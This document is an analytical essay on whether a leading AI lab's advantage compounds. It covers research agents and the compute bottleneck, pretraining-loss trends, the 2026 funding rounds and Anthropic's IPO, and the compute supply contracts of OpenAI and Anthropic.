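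The counterargument is that agents can get more out of the same chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better judgement reduces the number of useless experiments. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5, a lab whose agents chose experiments so well that it learned as much from its chips as it once did from twice as many would do research about 1.4 times as fast.

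Better research agents wouldn't widen the gap between a lab and its rivals if the rivals could buy the same agents. Any advantage would have to come from a model that the lab keeps to itself, or from knowing how to use the agents better.

In one test, agents found only small efficiency gains. METR compared how much agents and humans must spend to achieve the same improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, starting from a version that contestants had already improved 78 times. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and the others achieved smaller gains or none. The budget above which humans were the better value was at most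 $3,300.

The Decoder points out that newer models might do better. A heavily optimised program also leaves fewer improvements to find. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic is more directly relevant to the bottleneck. METR found no significant limit from algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the limits changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

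The compute bottleneck makes runaway progress less likely, but it also makes compute what separates one lab from another. A follower with excellent agents but few chips would gain little from those agents. Anyone who uses the bottleneck to argue against an intelligence explosion should therefore worry more about a lab that has secured most of the chips.

### Whether rivals are speeding up too

OpenAI's published data show that Anthropic isn't the only lab to accelerate. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam is more sceptical of such figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show slower gains on messy real work than benchmarks had led people to expect.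 He largely leaves out Anthropic because it hasn't released data of the same quality.

The longest record is of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its initial training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports this figure for models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI's code that the models hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model scored about 0.76 and began solving open problems in mathematics.

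In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio probably overstates how unusual the recent pace is. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.23 in somewhat under four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. The recent pace is two to three times that long-run average.

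Agents don't seem to be the main cause of the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The LessWrong user gw (2026) makes a similar argument from public information in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of saved-up research and spare compute at once. On this account, the rapid progress comes from a backlog and should slow once the backlog is gone.

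OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight because the company had little reason to play down automation in that post, which warns that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. But why a rival speeds up doesn't much affect who pulls ahead at first. If Anthropic doubled its pace with agents while OpenAI doubled its own by fixing its pretraining, the gap between them would stay about the same. The cause matters later, because a backlog of pretraining fixes runs out while agents keep improving.

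The dates don't establish which lab accelerated first. Anthropic's acceleration starts in October 2025 and OpenAI's in February 2026, but a difference of a few months could easily come from the methods. METR measured Anthropic's finished models on benchmarks, while Cotra and Denain measured OpenAI's models before most of the training that improves benchmark scores. METR also chose October 2025 as the dividing line for a noisy series.

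An earlier acceleration in AI progress spread across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Several labs had copied these models within months of OpenAI's o1, so the new method sped up the whole field without giving OpenAI a lasting lead. Improvements in research agents could spread in the same way, unless labs keep them secret for longer.

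### Comparing two labs at the same level

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve next to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls over time at both labs. Publishing the curves together is the first step towards comparing the labs' progress, but two curves aren't enough to calculate how far one lab is behind the other. OpenAI had already warned that labs test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. Kaplan adds that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning.

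Labs also divide text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token aren't directly comparable. Suppose one lab's model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while another's splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 0.95. The second model predicts the file better, because its total loss is 760 against 800, even though its average is higher. Labs could avoid this problem by reporting loss per character on a shared sample that none of them has trained on, alongside scores on common benchmarks.

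They would also have to include unreleased models and give the date when each one became available to the lab's own researchers. Release dates can lag internal availability by months, as Anthropic's three unreleased models show. METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities a lagging measure because a model's score appears only after the research behind it is finished. Separating the effect of agents from other causes would require data on each lab's research compute, staff numbers and use of agents over the same period. The cleanest evidence would come from randomly assigning some teams to use last quarter's agents for a few months, but any lab in a race will be reluctant to slow its own researchers.

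With such data, one could compare the labs' rates of progress at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. Suppose the leader was improving at 28 points a year when it reached 170 points on a shared index, and the follower got there three months later. If the follower also improves at 28 points a year from there, the lag will stay at three months. If it improves at only 24 points a year, the next 14 points will take it seven months instead of the leader's six, and the lag will grow to four months.

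A difference like that would show that the leader is pulling away, but not that its agents are the reason. The leader might have had more compute or better staff at that level. Cumulative advantage would appear as a difference that remains after allowing for those inputs and grows with the lead, or as evidence that the lead itself had brought in the extra inputs. An outside evaluator with METR's level of access to two labs could check this and publish only the change in the lag. Rivals would learn much less from that than from the material Anthropic redacted.

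## Whether investors' money follows the leader and keeps it ahead

Money is the most flexible extra input a lead could bring in, because a lab can spend it on compute or staff. The proposed loop depends on a lab's *valuation*, the price investors put on the whole company. If investors think a lab is ahead, they expect bigger profits from it and pay more for its shares. The lab can then raise a given sum by selling a smaller stake, and the money helps it build its next model sooner.

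### What a higher valuation buys

Suppose two labs each raise $50 billion. One is worth $1 trillion after the round and sells 5 percent of itself. The other is worth $500 billion and sells 10 percent. If both do this four times at the same valuations, the original owners keep about 81 percent of the more valuable lab and 66 percent of the other.

To raise $50 billion, a leading lab valued at $1 trillion sells 5 percent of itself, while a follower valued at $500 billion sells 10 percent. If the valuations are accurate, both stakes are worth $50 billion, so the leader gets no discount. It can, however, raise more. Founders and staff will give up only so much of a company, and if each lab is willing to sell 10 percent, the leader raises $100 billion and the follower $50 billion.

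The leader's capital is truly cheaper only if investors accept a lower return because they think the lab is a safer bet, or overpay for its shares because they overrate it. A lab that got ahead by luck could benefit if investors misjudged its risk or its value, and could use the money to build a real lead.

Lenders may also favor the leader. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and that its riskier debt pays about 8.5 percent interest. OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. On $50 billion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $500 million a year.

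To illustrate with invented numbers how strong the loop might be, suppose a three-month lead raises a lab's valuation by 20 percent and investors pay for half of its compute. If the lab and its rival sell the same fraction of themselves each year, the lab gets 10 percent more compute than the rival. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, this adds about 0.6 months a year to the lead, a growth rate of about 0.2 a year. Hassabis's remark about six-month copying implied that leads fade at about 1.4 a year, seven times as fast.

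On these numbers, investors' money could add to the other loops but couldn't keep a lab ahead on its own. This loop should also weaken as labs pay for more of their compute from sales, as Anthropic already does.

### When a valuation falls

The loop can also work against a company. In a *down round*, a company sells shares at a lower price than in its previous round. It has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount, and new investors may suspect that earlier ones overvalued it.

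A down round also makes it harder to keep and recruit staff, because labs pay people partly in shares. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that employees could sell shares at $687.69 each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. If a researcher accepted $1 million of shares at that price and the next round set the price 30 percent lower, the grant would be worth $700,000, and a rival could offer to make up the difference. A researcher with options to buy shares at $687.69 would have no reason to use them, because the shares would be worth only about $481.

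If a lab's share price fell by 30 percent, it would have to give a new recruit 43 percent more shares to make the same $1 million offer, which would dilute everyone else's stake. A struggling lab may therefore delay raising money, or raise less than it needs, to avoid making the lower price official.

### Early luck in grants and venture capital

Investors may prefer a leading lab simply because they recognise a good company. Testing whether success itself attracts money would require comparing two equally good labs, only one of which got lucky, and there are too few labs for that. Researchers have made similar comparisons in science and in venture capital.

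In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt studied a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. Applicants who scored just above the funding threshold were probably hardly better than those just below it, so later differences between the two groups should come mostly from the grant. Over the next eight years, those just above the threshold raised twice as much grant money as those just below it, according to The Scientist's *Study*. *Inequality in science funding* (2018) reports that people who narrowly won between 2000 and 2008 were 50 percent more likely to be professors by the start of 2018 than those who narrowly lost.

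Part of the gap arose because the near-winners applied for fewer grants afterwards. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that winners had more resources to put into applying. Small labs might similarly stop trying to raise the sums needed to build frontier models. Rejection by outside investors is less likely to make a division of a rich company give up.

A larger problem for the loop is that money has to produce better work as well as more money. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that an early grant led to more research income later. Across the whole sample, the grant made no difference to the other academic outcomes it measured, although women who won one increased their citations and influence more than women who didn't. If funding for AI labs worked as it did across that sample, a leader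 would get richer without getting further ahead. That seems unlikely for spending on compute, which clearly improves models, but it could be true of any spending beyond what a lab's researchers can use well.

A setback may even help. *Early-career setback and future career impact* suggests that people who carry on after a failure may be unusually determined, may learn from it or may work harder, while success can breed complacency. The labs that have had to use compute sparingly are a plausible parallel.

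The evidence from venture capital is closer to the case of AI labs, because investors there have their own returns at stake. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) examined American firms that buy stakes in young companies. Its data covered 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), Samila's business school. One extra stock market listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate 1.6 percentage points higher on all its later investments, an improvement of 8 percent on the overall rate of about 20 percent. Among firms that invested in the same year, state, industry and stage of funding, the improvement was 4.3 percent.

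Skill could explain this, so the researchers predicted each firm's early results from how well *other* firms did with the same kinds of investment at the same time. This prediction reflects whether a firm started in a good place at a good time, but not its own talent for picking companies. Early success of this kind predicted later success just as strongly. The successful firms also showed no special ability to find the next promising industry or region.

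Firms with early successes did gain access to different deals. They joined larger groups of investors and moved towards later funding rounds, when it is easier to tell which companies are doing well. Founders and other investors apparently mistook luck for ability. Nanda and colleagues also cite earlier research in which founders accepted worse terms from more prestigious investors, so a firm's reputation could get it better terms even if it had done little to earn that reputation.

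But the effect is small, since an extra 1.6 percentage points means less than one additional listing in the next 50 investments. The effect also fades, although differences between firms can last a decade or more.

For AI labs, the main question is how easily investors can tell quality from luck. They can compare benchmark scores within days of a release and see sales every quarter, so they should be better at this than a founder choosing between venture capital firms. But much of a lab's valuation depends on its profits in 2030, which are hard to predict from those figures, so an early reputation could matter a lot when investors estimate them.

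### The 2026 funding rounds

OpenAI started the year valued well above Anthropic. In January, City AM's *Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions as LLM race accelerates* put Anthropic at around $350 billion. On 27 February, OpenAI announced that it was raising $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. *The Shape of the Money* (Jordamøn, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion before the investment and $840 billion after it. By the end of March, the round had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion.

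In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). It overtook OpenAI within three months of the largest private funding round in history. The Indian Express took this as a sign that investors increasingly thought Anthropic had the commercial lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, but only Anthropic went ahead this year. OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion or more privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

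Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that another $26 billion came from a group of companies that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for a total of about $107 billion. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy more shares. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* puts the final total at $119.5 billion, including money from shares the seven founders sold.

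| Date (2026) | Lab | Money raised | Valuation | Part of the company sold per $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 1.2% |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 1.0% |
| November | OpenAI | $11 billion, and up to $9 billion more | $1.25 trillion | 0.8% |
| November | Anthropic | $107 billion, then $119.5 billion with the option | $1.5 trillion | 0.7% |

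The price of capital differed little between the labs in November, as the last column shows. OpenAI sold about 0.8 percent of the company for each $10 billion, and Anthropic about 0.7 percent. The amounts investors offered differed far more. Investors asked for over $500 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Mint, while OpenAI was still trying to fill a $20 billion round in early December. If a lead does bring in money, it seems to help mainly by letting a lab raise more, and less by getting it a slightly better price.

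Anthropic's valuation has moved a lot since then. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*). By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, their first close below the offer price (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*). On 3 December they closed at a record $121.04 (German financial site aktiencheck, *Anthropic Aktie*, 2026).

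That site gives a market value of about $1.6 trillion. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price included employees' options and restricted shares, and on that basis the company would now be worth about $2.2 trillion. The size of a lead over OpenAI, as measured by valuation, therefore depends on which shares are counted. A rise of almost 50 percent in nine days also suggests that valuations reflect much besides the quality of a lab's models.

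### Whether the listing narrowed OpenAI's options

In a Fortune commentary, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) argues that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap". Anthropic can raise money from the public, and investors can compare any OpenAI listing with Anthropic's. OpenAI's operating losses last quarter were 24 times as large as Anthropic's, so Pejic expects investors to demand a heavy discount. He thinks a listing that valued OpenAI well below $1.25 trillion would raise relatively little money and damage the company's story about its future. He concludes that the contest is now between Anthropic and Google.

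Some investors agree with part of this. One with shares in both labs told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). An adviser to wealthy investors said none of their clients was interested in OpenAI.

However, the listing can't have caused all of OpenAI's trouble, because OpenAI had scaled back its plans at least two weeks earlier. Hindustan Times attributes the cutback to a general slump in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres and new political obstacles to building them. Investors may have been saving their money for Anthropic's shares, but the slump also hurt Anthropic. In early November, potential buyers were discussing a valuation of only $1.2–1.3 trillion for it.

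OpenAI might not have to list far below $1.25 trillion, either. In late November, Anthropic's market value of $1.5 trillion was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. At the same multiple, the $35 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2026 would value it at $1.4 trillion. Larger losses would justify a lower multiple, perhaps a much lower one. But the day before Pejic's article appeared, Anthropic's shares were 46 percent above their offer price, so the comparison is more favorable to OpenAI than it was in November.

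OpenAI says it chose to wait before going public. Altman told Fortune that listing this year would be ill-advised because of the safety work ahead, and that "we don't feel pressure on that" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that the $122 billion from March "gives us flexibility" (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). Both statements came before the autumn slump, and a company that couldn't get a good price would have strong reason to call the delay a choice. The Decoder raised the concern about price in June, when it wrote that OpenAI risked losing ground in valuation if it listed then.

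An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company's annualised revenue grew by more than 70 percent in the third quarter. Dagens PS' *OpenAI går back 45 miljarder dollar* (2026) reports this reply, along with expected cash outflows of about $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The March round alone would cover both years and leave $37 billion, assuming that investors have handed over everything they promised. That is a fair amount of room, but the forecast outflow for 2026 had already risen by 80 percent.

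Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture capital investor, thinks quarterly revenue is the wrong thing to look at. He argues that OpenAI's investment in research and compute gives it a cost advantage that will matter more over the next two to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Khosla has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. If he is right, OpenAI is losing money now partly because it is building a future lead, and investors who avoid the company because of those losses are making a mistake.

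Pejic's case also rests on the claim that cash often translates "linearly" into better models. If research speeds up only with the square root of compute, a lab with half the money works about 70 percent as fast, not counting anything it copies from other labs. That would put it at a disadvantage but wouldn't by itself stop it from competing.

### Whether money has been what labs lack

By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. According to Mint, it still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, which together equal 93 percent of what it had raised. Another $50 billion from investors wouldn't have helped a lab in that position build its next model much sooner.

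Almost half of the total came from the May round, which Anthropic had hardly had time to spend. But without that round it would still have held about $67 billion, more than seven times what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. The shortage was in supplies rather than money. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, says almost every part of the AI supply chain is scarce, including data centres and power, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*.

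Unspent money can still help a lab get compute. Mint reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing capacity over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of these deals. Suppliers would be reluctant to sign such contracts with a lab that might run out of money, so Anthropic's large bank balance, though mostly unspent, may have secured chips that a poorer lab couldn't have booked. This makes the June figures weaker evidence against the loop than they first appear. The deals cost roughly $50–70 billion a year, and Anthropic's savings in June would have covered only two or three years of that, so money could become the limit later in the decade if sales disappoint.

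OpenAI's experience is harder to reconcile with a strong loop. Its 2025 revenue was nearly triple Anthropic's, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, and its valuation in February was more than twice Anthropic's a month earlier. If money reliably followed the leader and kept it ahead, OpenAI's lead should have grown.

Data centres take a year or two to build, so the $122 billion has barely begun to improve OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could still benefit from it in 2027 or 2028. But with a two-year delay, the compute often arrives after a lab has lost its lead. For money to lock in an advantage, the lab that raises it has to stay near the front until the compute arrives.

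Investors may also be slow to notice when another lab takes the lead. thezvi describes the third quarter as a rough patch for Anthropic, when its models compared less well with its rivals' and its revenue grew by "only" 45 percent in three months. In November, investors still wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic offered. They may have been looking ahead to the next models, as thezvi was. Or they may be following a reputation that takes several quarters to change, in which case a leading lab can release a few mediocre models and still attract investors.

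### Investors who back several labs

Many investors have backed competing labs. The investment firm Coatue helped lead Anthropic's funding round in January and put money into OpenAI in November. Sequoia Capital, a major backer of OpenAI, joined the same Anthropic round. An investor that owns part of both labs has less reason to want one to drive the other out of business, because it would lose its investment in the lab that failed.

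Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most large institutions will in effect buy a bit of every big AI company, although momentum will matter "at the margins". If investors divide their money in proportion to the labs' current valuations, reinforcement is proportional, as in the plain Pólya urn. The leader then pulls away only if enough investors chase momentum instead. Investors who think the second-placed lab is a bargain help it catch up.

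Index funds almost mechanically invest in line with companies' valuations. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December, and *Anthropic Aktie* cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds will have to buy more than $12 billion of its shares. The funds will buy most of these from other shareholders, so Anthropic won't receive the money directly. It would benefit only if the buying raised its share price, which would let it sell new shares or pay staff on better terms. OpenAI can't benefit in this way while it stays private.

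Labs further behind can raise large sums too. xAI raised $20 billion before it merged with SpaceX, and DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion round in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Google can draw on its parent company's profits and has announced plans to raise another $80 billion.

The largest backers often want sales as well as a return on their shares. Nvidia and Microsoft have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they also sell chips and cloud services, on which the labs spend much of the money they raise.

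## Whether chip and cloud suppliers favour the leading lab

A lab with money can buy compute only if suppliers have enough to sell. In August 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, told investors that its customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next year. It expected growth of only about 70 percent, because its own suppliers couldn't keep up. Martin (2026) estimates in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that this could leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet. If suppliers serve the leading lab first during such a shortage, its lead gets it compute that a rival with the same money can't buy.

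### Why price alone doesn't allocate compute

Buyers of AI chips face long waits as well as higher prices, which suggests that sellers have not raised prices enough to end the shortage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May, so a lab renting on a fixed budget got about 23 percent less compute. Martin found that Nvidia's resellers face delays of up to a year on some systems, although one manufacturer that had built up stock could ship certain models within weeks.

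A supplier that charges as much as it can today may push its biggest customers into designing their own chips. It also must decide years ahead how much capacity to build, so it cares whether a customer will still be buying when a new plant opens. PC Gamer's *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'* reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, said in March that memory makers could rely on his promise to use a new plant's output.

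Inputs other than chips are also in short supply. Nvidia says memory is now its tightest constraint, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (joining chips and memory into one unit) as the bottlenecks of 2025. Data centres also need land and a grid connection, and regulators influence who gets connected. In June, the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

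Suppose suppliers have 100 units of compute, the leading lab wants 60, and three smaller labs want 30 each. Total demand is 150, so if suppliers ration in proportion to orders, each lab gets two-thirds of its order, which is 40 units for the leader and 20 for each rival. If suppliers serve the leader first, it gets 60 and each rival gets about 13. The leader then has 4.5 times as much compute as each rival instead of twice as much, even though demand and budgets haven't changed. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, the leader works 2.1 times as fast as each rival instead of 1.4 times.

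Proportional rationing also rewards exaggeration. If the leader asks for 120 units when it needs only 60, it gets 57, nearly as much as if it were served first. If its rivals double their orders too, everyone gets the same share as before, and the supplier can't tell how much compute anyone needs. One solution is to make buyers pay for what they order whether they use it or not.

Priority in the strict sense means that a supplier serves the leader ahead of a rival that offers the same price and terms. A leader that gets more chips or cloud capacity by outbidding its rivals does so because it can pay more, which a follower with a rich parent company could match. Priority and greater spending power both help the leader, but only priority would keep a follower behind after it had raised as much money.

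### How labs secure supplies

The simplest way for a lab to secure supplies ahead of its rivals is to pay early. OpenAI paid the utility Georgia Power an undisclosed "meaningful amount" to reserve 3.2 gigawatts for a data centre, with the power arriving between 2028 and 2032. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports that the payment gave the utility the confidence to build more power plants. Prepayment is also common in cloud computing. Of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to pay Oracle, $75 billion involves customers paying in advance or supplying their own chips, 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*.

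A long contract that the buyer can't cancel gives the supplier similar security without the cash upfront. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of that $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic writes of its contract with Google that "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". A promise like this is worth more from a lab that seems likely to survive the next seven years, which is one way a reputation for leading could help a lab get compute.

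Suppliers also exchange compute for a stake in the lab. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, which invested $5 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The chip maker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply compute that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. A supplier in such a deal partly funds its own sale and, as a shareholder, loses money if the lab runs short of chips.

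Finally, a lab can help design its own chips. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom have developed one called Jalapeño for running models, and Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of it in its 2027 financial year. Anthropic is also designing chips, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Custom chips make a lab less dependent on how Nvidia allocates its supply, but they still need memory, packaging and power. Economies of scale also make the design cost easier to justify for a lab that will use a large number of chips.

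Early access to a new generation of chips would be more direct priority. Anthropic has booked Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems through the British cloud company Nscale, and AMD's next chips for delivery from 2027. But nothing in the published terms indicates that it will get either before its rivals.

### The contracts of 2026

In early November, Anthropic disclosed that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, equipment leases and data centres. This total covers more than the $475 billion of long-term capacity deals in earlier reports, and some of the payments run to 2045. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026). The Google figure below is from the same article, and the other figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO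 filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
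| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | $41 billion | 2034 | Partly |

Anthropic expects to spend another $125–150 billion on Google's chips. The $895 billion leaves this out because the deals have no fixed dollar commitment.

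OpenAI projected in July that it would spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from $600 billion earlier in the year. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month with a higher figure, which may be partly because it includes other infrastructure. OpenAI's contracts include 6 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, most of it still under development, and a $138 billion deal with Amazon over eight years. OpenAI has also committed to spend an extra $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, with no published timetable.

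OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals aren't comparable, because OpenAI's is a spending forecast to 2030 and Anthropic's is a sum of contracts, some of which last much longer. Capacity is a slightly better basis for comparison. *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) cites a count showing that Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the 11 months to September, on top of the 1 or 2 it already had. OpenAI plans to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic had the higher revenue at the time.

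### OpenAI's claim of a widening lead

In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo that presented compute as its main advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI said it had ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of compute and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. It expected to have a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts by the end of 2027, and Anthropic to have 7 or 8. Even if Anthropic reached 8, OpenAI wrote, its own growth was "materially ahead and widening", according to Mint (2026).

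The forecast implies a wider gap in gigawatts. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts and Anthropic 8, the difference would grow from 0.5 to 4. But the relative pace of research depends on the ratio, which would rise only from about 1.4 to 1.5. If OpenAI reached 10 gigawatts instead, the ratio would fall to 1.25.

Anthropic seems to be catching up with OpenAI so far. It spent only $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. By 2025 its cloud bill was a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. If its spending keeps growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, its bill will be about 53 percent of OpenAI's in 2026 and 71 percent in 2027. By May, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

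When Anthropic began its run of contracts in October 2025, it had less compute than OpenAI and about a third of the revenue, yet suppliers still sold it enormous amounts of capacity. This is fairly good evidence against strong favouritism towards the leader. Suppliers may have been responding to a different kind of lead, since Anthropic's coding agents were selling extremely well, but if so, their preference helped the smaller lab catch up. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also treats Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier labs' compute.

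Ordering late did hurt Anthropic, which suffered outages and stopped supporting some outside agent platforms. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's caution about buying compute looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive". In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. So a lab that is short of compute can sometimes get more by paying extra, which suggests that ability to pay still matters a lot, even in a shortage.

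### Looking for priority in how suppliers behave

There is little direct evidence of how suppliers choose between labs. Huang told the March conference that Nvidia had secured so much memory and packaging that it could say "no problem" when Microsoft's chief executive asked for a few gigawatts. That sounds like priority for a huge customer, but Huang was speaking to investors and had every reason to boast about his supply chain. Microsoft also rents chips to several labs, so priority for Microsoft isn't the same as priority for OpenAI.

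Huang said he kept disappointing customers, who got far fewer chips than they wanted. According to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋：所有客户抢着买英伟达芯片，我却不断让他们失望*, he disclosed how much supply there was so that no customer would suspect him of shorting them. That would fit something like proportional rationing, but it doesn't show how many chips each customer got. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang always watched closely how Nvidia divided chips among cloud companies. His judgement may therefore have mattered a lot, and his successor could make different choices.

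In at least one case, Nvidia seems to have favoured smaller buyers. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some big cloud companies found Nvidia's hardware too expensive and looked elsewhere, just as Nvidia was about to receive an "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang responded by financing purchases by smaller cloud companies. Some commentators suspect that Nvidia exaggerated the shortage to keep prices up, but this is speculation and fits poorly with the delays resellers describe.

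Nvidia can help small cloud companies without helping small labs. Nscale and Lambda, which both rent out Nvidia chips, have together promised Anthropic up to about $86 billion of capacity. When a small lab tries to rent from such companies, a bigger one may have already booked the next few years' supply. In that case the bigger lab gets ahead by committing to rent more capacity for longer, without Nvidia having to choose between them.

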